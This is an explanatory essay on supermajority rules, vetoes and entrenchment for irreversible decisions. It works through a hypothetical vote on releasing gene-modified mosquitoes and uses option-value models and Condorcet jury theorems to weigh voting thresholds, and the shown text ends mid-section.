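# Supermajorities, vetoes and entrenchment for irreversible decisions

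## What are supermajorities, vetoes and entrenchment, and when is a decision irreversible?

A voting rule sets how much support a proposal needs before it takes effect. Most everyday votes use a simple majority, which is more than half of the votes cast. Many institutions set a higher bar for some decisions. The United States Senate needs a three-fifths vote to close a debate, nearly all constitutions require more than a simple majority to amend them, and criminal juries must usually be unanimous or close to it. Schwartzberg's *Counting the Many* traces such rules back to medieval papal elections, where they replaced unanimity because some electors went on disagreeing. Today they serve nearly the opposite purpose, which is to restrain majorities. One reason people give for this restraint is that some decisions cannot be undone, so a majority that turns out to be wrong cannot correct its mistake.

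### One vote under different rules

Suppose an assembly of 100 members must decide whether to release mosquitoes genetically modified to stop malaria. The mosquitoes would spread on their own, and nobody could recall them. Sixty members vote in favour and 40 against.

Under a simple majority, the release goes ahead. A supermajority rule requires a fixed share of votes above half to make a change. If no proposal gets enough votes, the default applies, which here means no release. With a two-thirds bar, the proposal needs 67 votes, so its 60 votes fall seven short. Unanimity requires all 100 votes, so a single objector could stop the release.

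If ten named members, say those from the district where the release would take place, can veto it by a majority among themselves, the count of 60 to 40 no longer settles the outcome on its own. The release stops if at least six of the ten are among the 40, and otherwise goes ahead. Six of these members could block a proposal that the other 94 all supported.

| Rule | Yes votes needed | Result at 60 to 40 | Smallest group that can block |
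|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | Release | Any 50 |
| Three-fifths | 60 | Release | Any 41 |
| Two-thirds | 67 | No release | Any 34 |
| Unanimity | 100 | No release | Any 1 |
| Simple majority, with a veto for a named ten | 51 | Depends on the ten | Six of the ten, or any 50 |

The last column is calculated by subtraction. If a proposal needs *q* yes votes out of *n*, then *n* − *q* + 1 members can stop it by voting no. For two-thirds of 100, that is 100 − 67 + 1 = 34, so a two-thirds rule is the same as a veto for any 34 members. Goodin and List (2003) treat the two as equivalent for this reason in *Special Majorities Rationalized*. Both are forms of minority veto, which is the power of a defined minority, whether a number of voters or a named group, to stop a decision. However, any member can be one of the 34, whereas membership of the ten is fixed.

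The Council of the European Union, where member governments vote, passes most laws with the support of 55% of the states, provided they hold 65% of the population. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, a blocking minority must also include at least four states. Three very large countries therefore cannot block a law on their own, even if the other 24 hold less than 65% of the population.

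Some minority powers fall short of a block. A suspensive veto can delay a decision for a set time but not stop it. The EU has something close. According to the EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote*, states that lose a vote but reach 55% of the threshold for a block may call for a postponement while the Council looks for a solution. A submajority rule lets a minority of a set size make something happen. Vermeule's *Submajority Rules* (2005) gives the example of the clause in the US Constitution that lets one-fifth of the members present in either house force a roll-call vote. A power can be both a suspensive veto and a submajority rule, as it would be if any 20 members of the mosquito assembly could delay the release for a year.

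Entrenchment means making a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law. Without it, a simple majority can repeal a supermajority rule and then make the decision by simple majority too. If the assembly had adopted its two-thirds rule by ordinary law, fifty-one members could repeal it one day and vote to release the mosquitoes the next.

### Two-thirds of what?

All 100 members voted in the example, which rarely happens in real assemblies. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, argues that a voting rule is incomplete until it states what number the fraction applies to. If 40 of 100 members vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 abstain or stay away, the proposal has two-thirds of the votes cast but not a majority of all members, which would take 51. A majority of all members can therefore be harder to reach than two-thirds of the votes cast.

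Vermeule also calculates the fewest votes that can pass a measure when the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, is 51. A simple majority of votes cast can be as few as 26 votes, and a two-thirds majority as few as 34. If the fraction is taken of the whole membership instead, the minimums are 51 and 67. Starting from a simple majority of votes cast, raising the fraction to two-thirds therefore adds eight votes to the minimum, while counting the whole membership adds 25.

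Some outcomes have depended on whether the threshold was a share of the votes cast or of everyone entitled to vote. When the US Senate voted on the Twelfth Amendment, 22 of its 34 members voted in favour and 10 against, with two not recorded. That met the two-thirds threshold for votes cast, which was 22, and the amendment became part of the Constitution, but two-thirds of the membership would have been 23. In Scotland's 1979 referendum on devolution, a majority of votes cast was not enough. Queen Mary University of London's *A kingdom on the brink* recounts that a backbench MP, George Cunningham, had added a condition that 40% of the eligible electorate vote yes, which one nationalist MP called a "booby trap". Yes won 51.6% of the votes but only 32.8% of eligible electors, as Dickson reports in *The campaign of 18 years ago was doomed to fail*, and the proposal fell.

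The base also determines the effect of an abstention. In the EU Council, an abstention counts as a vote against under the qualified majority rule. Under unanimity, it does not prevent a decision, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting system*. A government that abstains therefore helps block a proposal under the looser rule but not under the stricter one.

The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, recommends against minimum turnout requirements because they treat people who abstain the same as people who vote no. Qvortrup and Trueblood (2023), in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums*, reply that a proposal which fails for lack of turnout has a different political meaning from one that voters reject. That may be so, but the Commission's objection understates the problem, because abstaining can do more to defeat a proposal than voting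 no. Suppose more than half of 100 electors must take part, and 45 will vote yes. If ten opponents vote no, turnout is 55 and the proposal passes. If those ten stay at home, turnout is 45 and it fails.

There is a fairly strong case for requiring a supermajority of all members, not just of votes cast, when a decision is irreversible. If only 51 members of a 100-member assembly vote, a two-thirds rule that counts only votes cast would let 34 of them order a release of mosquitoes. A fuller session could later repeal a bad ordinary law passed this way, but it could not undo the release.

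### May's theorem and the equal treatment of options

The usual starting point for the defence of the simple majority is a theorem about choices between two options. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that the simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions. In plain words, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, they are:

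- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible pattern of votes, where a tie counts as a result.
- Anonymity: it matters how many people vote for an option, and it does not matter who they are.
- Neutrality: the rule treats the two options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: when voters move towards an option, the result never moves away from it, and if the vote was tied, a single voter's move breaks the tie.

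If each yes counts as +1 and each no as −1, the result under simple majority is yes when the sum is positive, no when it is negative, and a tie when it is zero. Reversing every vote reverses the sign of the sum, so the rule is neutral.

A two-thirds rule fails that test. If the assembly votes 60 to 40 in favour of releasing the mosquitoes, it does not release them. If every vote is reversed, making it 40 to 60, it still does not release them. The rule meets the other three conditions, so neutrality is the only one it violates. British Columbia's 2005 referendum on electoral reform is an example. Schwartzberg relates that reform needed 60% of the vote and got 57.7%, so the existing system survived with 42.3% support, which would not have been enough to introduce it.

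A veto for ten named members breaks both neutrality and anonymity. It breaks neutrality because the ten can stop a release but cannot order one, and anonymity because their votes can do what nobody else's can. Anyone who proposes such a veto has to defend both the tilt towards one option and the choice of the people who hold the veto.

A supermajority rule can avoid favouring one option by requiring the same supermajority for either, a version that Goodin and List examine. If the mosquito vote split 60 to 40, neither side would reach 67, and one more vote would not break the tie. This version therefore treats the options equally but gives up positive responsiveness. Goodin and List prove that no rule can combine a minority veto, equal treatment of the options, and freedom from ties in which one side has more votes. The symmetrical version suits some choices, such as picking between two candidates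 for a post that can stay vacant for a while. It makes little difference when the question is whether to take an irreversible step, because a deadlock has the same effect as a refusal. In either case, the mosquitoes stay in the laboratory.

Supermajorities can still be legitimate. May's conditions concern fairness between voters and between options, and sometimes there is good reason to treat options unfairly. Criminal trials deliberately favour acquittal, for example, because the law presumes innocence. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, written by a defender of such rules, argues that the breach of neutrality shows only that they need a justification, and compares them to the obstacles that people who tend to overeat put between themselves and food. Schwartzberg, a critic, argues that a supermajority rule affronts equal respect by weighing some citizens' judgments more heavily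 than others', but she allows that there may be moral or factual grounds for this in a few settings, including juries. Both sides therefore accept that supermajority rules need to be justified, and disagree about how often they can be. Goodin and List add that the size of the bias needs justifying as well as its direction. A reason to make releasing mosquitoes harder to approve doesn't establish whether the threshold should be 60, 67 or 90 percent.

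Irreversibility looks like a promising reason to treat the options differently, because the assembly can vote again next year if it refuses a release, but not once the release has happened. Whether this is enough depends first on what "irreversible" means.

### What makes a decision irreversible

Taken literally, "irreversible" applies to almost everything. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time runs in one direction, so every loss is permanent in some sense. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Whether an act counts as reversible also depends on how it is described. A government can tear up a highway it built in May, but it can never put that land to another use in May. On this literal reading, a rule that required a two-thirds vote for every irreversible decision would apply even to routine ones,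 such as setting the date of the next meeting.

People who worry about irreversible harm can use "irreversible" in at least three narrower senses. In the strict sense, a harm is irreversible if nothing will restore what was there before, as with deaths from air pollution or the extinction of a species.

More often, a decision can be reversed at a cost. Owners can return developed land to its earlier state, and even lost forests can be restored, sometimes at enormous expense. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is effectively permanent for most human purposes. Sunstein suspects that irreversibility lies on a continuum, so that the useful question is how much reversal would cost and how long it would take. On a workable definition, a decision is irreversible if its effects cannot be undone, or can be undone only at a prohibitive cost or after a very long time,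 though what counts as prohibitive is a matter of judgment.

The third sense concerns the loss of something unique. When people mourn a species of tiger, they mean that the loss is large and lasting, and also that nothing else, least of all money, would make up for it. Sunstein says this makes tigers different in kind from what might replace them, not infinitely valuable. A loss can be irreversible in another sense without being irreversible in this one. For example, a company cannot recover what it has spent on advertising, but there was nothing unique about the money. Sunstein later adds, in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), that outsiders may never know whether what they offer in repair is enough.

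These senses of irreversibility support different conclusions. When a decision is costly to reverse, there is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, and Sunstein thinks this can justify paying a premium for caution. By his account, the uniqueness of a loss does not favor any particular policy. It rules out treating the loss as a sum of money, which is important, but it does not by itself show that a voter should vote no.

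A change that is irreversible in any of these senses warrants special precautions only if it is also large and for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, and so is losing a tiny forest with no wildlife, but neither calls for such precautions. American courts apply a similar test when they decide whether to halt a project before trial, requiring that the harm be both irreparable and serious. Sunstein describes irreversibility as "a kind of amplifier", which seems right, because it makes a large harm worse but doesn't make a trivial harm serious.

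A voting rule for irreversible decisions therefore needs to test both how hard the effects are to reverse and how large the possible loss is. The mosquitoes clearly pass the first test. Whether they pass the second depends on what they would do to the ecosystem, which may be what the 60 and the 40 disagree about. Someone has to classify the proposal before anyone knows how many votes it needs, and members who oppose it have an incentive to describe it as irreversible and grave.

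They may also be overlooking the losses their own position can cause. Going ahead with something that should have been refused is a wrongful approval, and blocking something that should have gone ahead is a wrongful refusal. If the mosquitoes would have stopped malaria, the deaths from it during a year's delay are as irreversible as any caused by the release. Sunstein makes the same point about climate policy, where cutting emissions requires investment that can't be recovered and may increase reliance on nuclear power, which carries lasting risks. A supermajority requirement guards only against wrongful approvals, so it can be accused of bias toward the default.

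### Existential catastrophe

Existential catastrophe is at the far end of both scales, permanence and size. It means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* compares his successive definitions. The first, from 2002, covered outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently curtail its potential. A later version, which the review *Extinction of the human species* also uses, specifies potential for *desirable* development. The EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* notes that the species could survive indefinitely and still lose its potential. This could happen under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

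After an ordinary mistake, even a terrible one, survivors can repeal the law, compensate some of the victims and vote differently next time. Extinction leaves nobody to correct the error. If people survive an irreversible catastrophe, they may understand what went wrong but have no way to fix it. The usual reassurance about majority rule, that the losers of one vote can win a later one, doesn't help in either case.

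Even the definition of existential catastrophe is unsettled. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the term should apply to how things actually turn out or to how prospects look beforehand, and, if beforehand, whose probabilities count and whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value. A voting rule has to be based on prospects, since it must apply before anyone knows the outcome. Many decisions carry some tiny chance of disaster, so a rule that required a two-thirds majority for anything that might end in existential catastrophe would have to specify how likely the catastrophe must be, and by whose estimate.

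## Why would irreversibility call for more than a simple majority?

The economic argument for requiring a supermajority starts with one person deciding alone. When a step can't be undone and better information is coming, that person often does better to wait. The harder part is showing that a majority of voters would fail to wait when they should.

### The value of waiting

Two 1974 papers established the basic result. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* studied the development of wild land, and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

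In a made-up case, a single official decides whether to release the malaria mosquitoes. A release would save 1,000 lives in its first year. After that, it would be equally likely to save another 6,000 lives or to cause 4,000 deaths by disrupting the ecosystem. Trials will show which by the end of the year.

Releasing now has an expected benefit of 1,000 + 3,000 − 2,000 = 2,000 lives. Waiting gives up the first year's 1,000 but lets the official release the mosquitoes only if the trials go well, which is worth half of 6,000, or 3,000, so waiting is better. If the official could recall the mosquitoes after bad news, releasing them now would be better still, at 4,000.

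An official who replaced the uncertain later effect with its average, a gain of 1,000, would see no reason to wait, because 2,000 now is more than 1,000 next year. Henry proved that this shortcut leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher likewise concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity to some extent.

The option value in this case is 2,000 lives, because waiting is worth 3,000 lives with the trial results and 1,000 without them. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. A delay in which nobody learns anything useful therefore has no option value. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Here the value of information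 is only 1,000 lives, because without the trial results the official would release the mosquitoes at once, which is worth 2,000 lives, compared with 3,000 for waiting with the results.

Option value must also be weighed against the losses from delay. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the rule that an investor should go ahead only when deferring costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Here waiting would lose 1,000 lives and the information is worth 2,000, so the official should wait. If the release would instead save 3,000 lives in its first year, the official should go ahead at once, even if it is irreversible.

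There are exceptions. Hanemann notes that some conclusions change when the choice is how much to develop, not just whether to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

### Why a majority might not wait

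So far this is a reason to wait, but not a reason to require a supermajority. If all 100 members of the assembly accepted the official's figures and cared equally about every life, they would all vote to wait, and a simple majority would work as well as any other rule. Requiring a supermajority helps only if a simple majority would undervalue waiting.

After Britain voted to leave the European Union, the economist Kenneth Rogoff complained that a country should not make irreversible changes based on a narrow result "that might prevail only during a brief window of emotion". Moldovanu and Rosar (2019) quote this at the start of an early version of their model in *Brexit*. In the published version of *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is emotional.

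In the model, a large electorate votes repeatedly on whether to stay or leave. Staying gives everyone a payoff of 1/2 for that period and lets them vote again in the next. Leaving is permanent, and from then on it gives some people (the winners) 1 and the others 0 in each period. The share of winners, *p*, and who they are both vary at random from period to period. Before each vote, people know whether leaving would make them winners or losers in the current period, but not in later ones. A discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. At *d* = 0.9, a payoff next period is worth 90% of the same payoff now.

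If leaving were reversible, a planner who wants the highest average payoff would leave whenever more than half the people were winners, as a simple majority would. Because leaving is permanent, the planner would leave only if the average gain this period, *p* − 1/2, is at least as large as the option value of staying.

Call the share at which the two are equal *c*. Next period, having stayed turns out to be worth nothing extra if the share of winners is *c* or more, because the planner then leaves anyway. If the share is below *c*, having stayed is worth the shortfall, *c* − *p*. The option value is the average of these amounts, discounted by one period, which gives Moldovanu and Rosar's central equation:

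*c* − 1/2 = *d* × average of max(0, *c* − *p*)

Suppose *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It then falls below *c* with probability *c*, and the average shortfall when it does is *c*/2, so the right-hand side is *d* × *c*²/2. Rearranging gives *dc*² − 2*c* + 1 = 0, and the solution that lies between 0 and 1 is

*c* = (1 − √(1 − *d*)) / *d*

The best threshold is therefore about 69% at *d* = 0.8, 76% at 0.9 and 91% at 0.99. As *d* approaches zero and the future stops mattering, the threshold falls to 50%.

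These percentages depend heavily on the time between votes. Someone who discounts the future by 2% a year should want a threshold of about 88% if the vote is held every year, but about 70% if it is held every ten. The yearly figure also assumes that each year's opinion is independent of the year before, which is rarely true.

A simple majority goes wrong in this model even if every voter understands option value. Take *d* = 0.8 and a period in which 60% are winners. The average gain from leaving is 0.1, while the option value of staying is about 0.17 under a simple majority and 0.19 under the best threshold, so the electorate as a whole should stay. But each winner gains 0.5 by leaving now, well above either option value, and so votes to leave, ignoring the losers' loss. The same selfishness does no harm when decisions are reversible, because a winner's gain then equals a loser's loss and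 the larger group is right. With a 69% threshold, everyone still votes selfishly, but the electorate leaves only when there are enough winners for the average gain to cover the option value.

This explanation depends on voters being polarised. In the 2019 version, Moldovanu and Rosar add voters with moderate stakes, clustered around the middle. When only 20% of the electorate is polarised, a simple majority is the best of the available rules. A supermajority is generally best once at least half is polarised. The explanation also depends on interests changing over time. If the same people would win in every period, it is right to do what the current majority wants, and this explanation gives no reason to require a larger one.

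### Steps that are never worth taking

Sometimes the planner should never leave, however popular leaving becomes. Suppose only 40% of people are winners on average. Leaving then loses an average of 0.1 in every later period, and it can gain at most 0.5 now, if everyone is currently a winner. The later losses outweigh even that gain once *d* exceeds five-sixths. In general, leaving is never worthwhile if average support *m* is below one-half and *d* is at least 1/(2(1 − *m*)).

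A simple majority may leave anyway, because voters' expectations of each other can be self-fulfilling. In one of Moldovanu and Rosar's illustrations, average support is about 43% and *d* is 0.9. If people expect the electorate never to leave, staying is worth 0.64 to each of them in future payoffs. A current winner would gain only 0.5 by leaving, so even the winners vote to stay. But if people expect everyone else to vote on today's interests, each vote has a 40% chance of producing a decision to leave, so leaving will probably happen soon whatever any one of them does. Staying is then worth only 0.31, and the winners vote to leave.

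A high enough bar removes the bad outcome by making leaving a more distant prospect, which raises the value of staying enough that even current winners prefer it. In this illustration, the bar has to be above roughly 78%. I find this a better argument for a supermajority than option value alone, because everyone in the electorate, including the winners, would agree to the higher bar.

Moldovanu and Rosar also conclude that setting the required majority too low can do far more harm than setting it too high. As *d* approaches 1, the loss from leaving too hastily under a simple majority can grow without limit. Where leaving is usually a good idea, the loss from too high a requirement stays below 1, because people who would lose from leaving today but expect to gain from it later start voting to leave rather than face a very long wait.

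This compares worst cases across environments, and it doesn't hold in all of them. When support is uniformly distributed, their formula for the future advantage of staying under a bar *k* becomes *dk*(1 − *k*) / (2(1 − *dk*)), where a higher value is better for the electorate.

| Bar | *d* = 0.8 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Two-thirds | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
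| 90% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

At *d* = 0.8 or 0.9, near-unanimity does much worse than a simple majority. A two-thirds rule does better than a simple majority in all three columns, so the model is a better argument for a moderate supermajority than for an extreme one.

### How tomorrow's rule changes today's vote

Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, study a shorter process, with two periods, in which voters learn about their own interests. In each period that a project runs, it costs everyone the same amount and pays 1 to each winner. Each person has an even chance of being a winner in each period, independently of everyone else and of the other period. Voters can approve the project permanently in the first period, or vote again in the second, once they know whether they would gain from it then.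 They choose the voting rule before they know the project's cost, which is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1.

If the first vote were final, a simple majority would be the best rule. With a second vote, the best threshold lies between 7/11 (63.6%) and about two-thirds, and a simple majority is then the worst rule, worse even than unanimity. Messner and Polborn report that a supermajority still beats a simple majority when costs are moderately unevenly distributed, though not always. If every project cost exactly 1/4, a simple majority would be best.

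A higher bar can make good projects pass sooner. Take a project that costs 0.2 per period, in a large electorate. Someone who would lose today expects −0.2 now and +0.3 next period, a total of 0.1. Under a simple majority, the project has about an even chance of passing next time, so waiting is worth about 0.15. That is more than 0.1, so this person votes no. Under a two-thirds rule, the project would almost never pass next time, because with so many voters the share of winners stays close to half. Waiting is then worth almost nothing, so today's losers vote yes along with the winners, and the project passes unanimously.

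The reverse happens with bad projects. If the cost is 0.8, a current winner expects +0.2 now and −0.3 later, a total of −0.1. But under a simple majority, waiting carries an even chance of suffering the −0.3 without the earlier 0.2, an expected loss of 0.15. The winner therefore votes for the project despite expecting it to be harmful. Under a two-thirds rule, the project is unlikely to pass later, so the winner votes no.

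The option to wait can also leave a group worse off in this way. A person deciding alone can always ignore the option, but a voter can't stop others from using it. Without a second vote, everyone would reject the project that costs 0.8. Messner and Polborn prove that, with more than five voters, a single final vote by simple majority gives a better average result than two chances to vote under the best fixed supermajority. The difference approaches zero as the electorate grows.

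Two of Messner and Polborn's extensions weaken the link between supermajorities and irreversibility. When the group can set a different threshold for each vote, the best first threshold is close to a simple majority in a large group, and the best second threshold is at least 7/11. So most of the benefit comes from making later approval harder, rather than the first irreversible step. And when the group has up to a one-half chance of being able to cancel the project at no cost, the best threshold still lies between 7/11 and three-quarters, provided that cancelling needs the same supermajority. Messner and Polborn therefore make a good case for supermajorities when people can't predict how a project will affect them, but a weaker one for reserving supermajorities for irreversible decisions.

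### The cost of holding out

Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, take a less favourable view of high majority thresholds. In their model, a committee considers one proposal per period until enough members accept one. Each proposal has a value common to all members, plus a personal gain or loss for each. Members know what a proposal is worth to them and vote for it if that exceeds what they expect from waiting.

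Under unanimity, a proposal must satisfy even the member it treats worst, so the committee turns down good proposals and loses time. If too few votes are required, members accept poor proposals for fear that a majority will later adopt something even worse for them. Compte and Jehiel show that a simple majority is the best rule for a large committee of patient members when personal gains and losses are symmetrical.

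In their illustration, the best possible proposal is worth 3 to the average member, and members' personal gains and losses are spread evenly from −1 to 1. A simple majority achieves 3, a two-thirds rule about 2.67, and unanimity 2. A one-third threshold also yields about 2.67, because the committee accepts a proposal too soon.

In this model, accepting a proposal permanently ends the search, so the decision is as final as leaving is in Moldovanu and Rosar's. Irreversibility by itself therefore doesn't justify a supermajority. Unlike Moldovanu and Rosar's members, Compte and Jehiel's know exactly what they are getting, and nothing they learn later can make them regret it. A committee choosing between building sites is in roughly that position, whereas an assembly deciding on the mosquitoes may later learn something that makes it regret its decision.

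Two further points limit the result. Compte and Jehiel observe that unanimity is best when a committee of fixed size becomes patient enough. A later version of their paper, *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, gives a general formula in which the best voting threshold equals the probability that a given member does better than average from a proposal. If a typical proposal gives 80% of members slightly more than the average and leaves 20% far below it, the best threshold is about 80%. In their model, a high threshold is therefore best when harm falls heavily on a few.

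Delay is also less wasteful if the group learns in the meantime. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* models a committee that gathers information before it decides, and finds that stricter voting rules lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. Under a simple majority, impatient members can more easily cut deliberation short.

### If the loss could be existential

None of these models includes a catastrophe, and their thresholds depend on assumptions that a possible catastrophe would upset.

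Waiting is safe in all of these models. In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, it is always worth 1/2. If it were worth 0.4, perhaps because people go on dying of malaria, the best threshold at *d* = 0.9 would fall from 76% to 52%. That is still above the 40% that would be best for a reversible decision, so option value still matters, but a fairly small loss from delay removes nearly all of the case for a supermajority. The threshold also falls if people can learn only by acting. Messner and Polborn contrast their model with one by Fernandez and Rodrik, in which information about a reform arrives only after its adoption, and a reform that would benefit most people may never begin.

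By contrast, Moldovanu and Rosar's model understates the majority needed when losses could be much larger than it allows. In the model, leaving can at worst give someone a payoff of 0 instead of 1/2 in each period. With uniformly distributed support, leaving and staying have the same average payoff in later periods, so leaving can gain at most 0.5, when everyone benefits today. If leaving also carries an expected loss of more than 0.5, no level of support can justify it. A catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 on the same scale would therefore rule out leaving if its probability were above one in 2,000.

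The same arithmetic applies when waiting might cause a catastrophe. If each period of delay carries an expected loss of 0.5, the best threshold drops to zero, and the planner should act at once whatever the level of support. Existential stakes can therefore push the threshold to either extreme, depending on whether acting or waiting is more dangerous. A supermajority rule suits only cases where the danger lies mainly in acting. Neither case favors two-thirds in particular, because the right decision depends much more on the probability of catastrophe than on the number of people who would benefit.

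These models also assume that voters know their present interests, which is doubtful for a new technology. Mistakes can move the right threshold in either direction. Suppose a proposal should pass only if at least 76% of voters would truly benefit. If 10% of people on each side misjudge their interests at random, a proposal that benefits 76% gets only about 71% of the vote, so the threshold should fall to 71%. If instead 10% of the losers wrongly believe they will benefit, and nobody errs the other way, the yes vote rises to about 78%, and the threshold should rise too. Shared overconfidence is the more worrying error when the loss could be existential, because a large majority may wrongly believe they will benefit.

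## Do higher thresholds lead to fewer wrong decisions?

The voters in the models above disagreed because their interests differed. Now suppose that everyone in the mosquito assembly wants to release the mosquitoes if they are safe and not otherwise, and that members disagree only because the evidence is hard to interpret. A higher threshold then makes wrongful approvals rarer and wrongful refusals more common. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is, how reliable the members are, and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

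### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the first result about groups of fallible judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one-half, and that the voters' errors are independent, so that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

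Even weak judges do well as a group under these conditions. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 members is right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. With 1,001 members, the majority would be wrong less than once in a billion votes.

An assembly of 101 such members, deciding by simple majority, would approve an unsafe release about 2% of the time and refuse a safe one equally often. A two-thirds rule, which needs 68 votes, would nearly eliminate unsafe approvals. But the assembly would then refuse a safe release 92% of the time, because a safe release gets only about 60% of the vote on average.

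### How big a lead is enough?

Suppose a wrongful approval is *L* times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Before the vote, the mosquitoes are as likely to be safe as unsafe. Each member is right with probability *q*; *h* members vote yes and *k* vote no.

If the mosquitoes are safe, the yes votes are the correct ones, and the probability of this particular pattern of votes is *q*ʰ(1 − *q*)ᵏ. If they are unsafe, the no votes are correct, and the probability is (1 − *q*)ʰ*q*ᵏ. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the mosquitoes are safe. Most of the terms cancel, leaving *q*/(1 − *q*) raised to the power *h* − *k*, which is the lead in votes. The assembly should approve if these odds are at least *L* to 1, which means that

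*h* − *k* ≥ ln *L* / ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))

With *L* = 100 and *q* = 0.6, the lead has to be at least 4.61/0.405, or 11.4 votes. If all 12 members of a committee vote, the lead is always an even number, so the committee needs a lead of 12. If everyone votes in a group of 101 or 1,001, the lead is always odd, so the group needs a lead of 13.

| Voters | Yes votes needed | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
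| 12 | 12 | 100% |
| 101 | 57 | 56.4% |
| 1,001 | 507 | 50.6% |

The required lead is a number of votes, not a share. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2004) compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. The second verdict is more likely to be correct because its lead is 14 votes, compared with 12 for the first.

For the assembly of 101, the losses under different rules look like this, counting a wrongful refusal as a loss of 1 and a wrongful approval as a loss of 100:

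| Votes needed | Unsafe release approved | Safe release refused | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.06 |
| 57 | 0.06% | 20% | 0.13 |
| 68 | Almost never | 92% | 0.46 |
| 101 | Almost never | Almost always | 0.50 |

The unequal stakes justify a higher threshold than a simple majority, but two-thirds is much too high. Its average loss is only slightly lower than that of never releasing anything, and both round to 0.50.

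The required lead grows slowly as the stakes rise, because it depends on the logarithm of *L*. If a wrongful approval were a million times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the required lead would be 35 votes, or 518 of 1,001. The members' reliability matters more. At *q* = 0.51 and *L* = 100, the assembly of 1,001 would need 559 votes, and in an assembly of 101 even a unanimous vote would not be enough.

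Prior odds also matter. In one of List's examples, jurors are right 60% of the time, only one defendant in 1,000 is guilty, and the court wants to be 99% sure before it convicts. Guilty votes then have to outnumber not-guilty votes by at least 29, so a jury of fewer than 29 could never convict, while 315 guilty votes out of 600 would be enough.

Requiring a fixed share of votes can also work less well as the group grows. List proves that if the required share is higher than each voter's probability of being right, the chance of approving something that deserves approval falls towards zero. In an assembly of 1,001 members who are each right 60% of the time, a two-thirds rule would block almost every safe release. He concludes that defenders of such a rule must either justify it on grounds other than accuracy, such as protecting minorities, or reject the assumptions of the jury theorem.

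### When voters lean the same way

The vote of 507 to 494 itself suggests that those assumptions are wrong. If 1,001 independent members were each right 60% of the time, the winning side would get about 600 votes, and a vote as close as 507 to 494 would almost never occur. Anyone who sees such a close vote should suspect that the members are barely better than chance. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, allow for this by treating the voters' reliability as unknown and estimating it from the vote. The probability that the majority is right then depends on the size of the group as well as on the lead.

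List shows that the lead alone is not enough to judge whether a proposal is safe if voters are better at recognising one kind of proposal than the other. For example, if they are more likely to be right about safe proposals than about unsafe ones, the same lead is weaker evidence of safety in a large group than in a small one.

He assumes that voters are right more than half the time about both safe and unsafe proposals. The case for a supermajority is much stronger without that assumption. Suppose members vote for 80% of safe releases but also for 55% of unsafe ones, perhaps because they have all heard more from the developers than from ecologists. In an assembly of 1,001, a simple majority would approve nearly every unsafe release. With *L* = 100, the best threshold is 689 votes, or about 69%, and the assembly would then very rarely approve an unsafe release or reject a safe one. The best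 percentage hardly changes if the assembly is ten times as large, so a fixed percentage makes sense here.

This is probably the best accuracy-based argument for something like a two-thirds rule, but it requires knowing which way the voters lean and roughly by how much. If they lean towards refusal instead, voting for only 45% of safe releases and 20% of unsafe ones, the best threshold for the same assembly is 321 votes, or 32%. A two-thirds rule would then block nearly all releases, both safe and unsafe.

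### When voters share the same evidence

A secret ballot stops members from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several causes that can mislead many voters at once, including shared evidence, a shared method or language, and a hot or noisy room. If one juror believes a lying witness, the others are more likely to believe that witness too.

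Suppose all 1,001 members rely on the same field trial of the mosquitoes, and there is a 5% chance that the trial is misleading. Each member is right 60% of the time if the trial is sound, but only 40% of the time if it is misleading. A vote of about 600 to 400 in favour could mean either that the mosquitoes are safe and the trial was sound, or that they are unsafe and the trial was misleading. The first explanation is 19 times as likely as the second.

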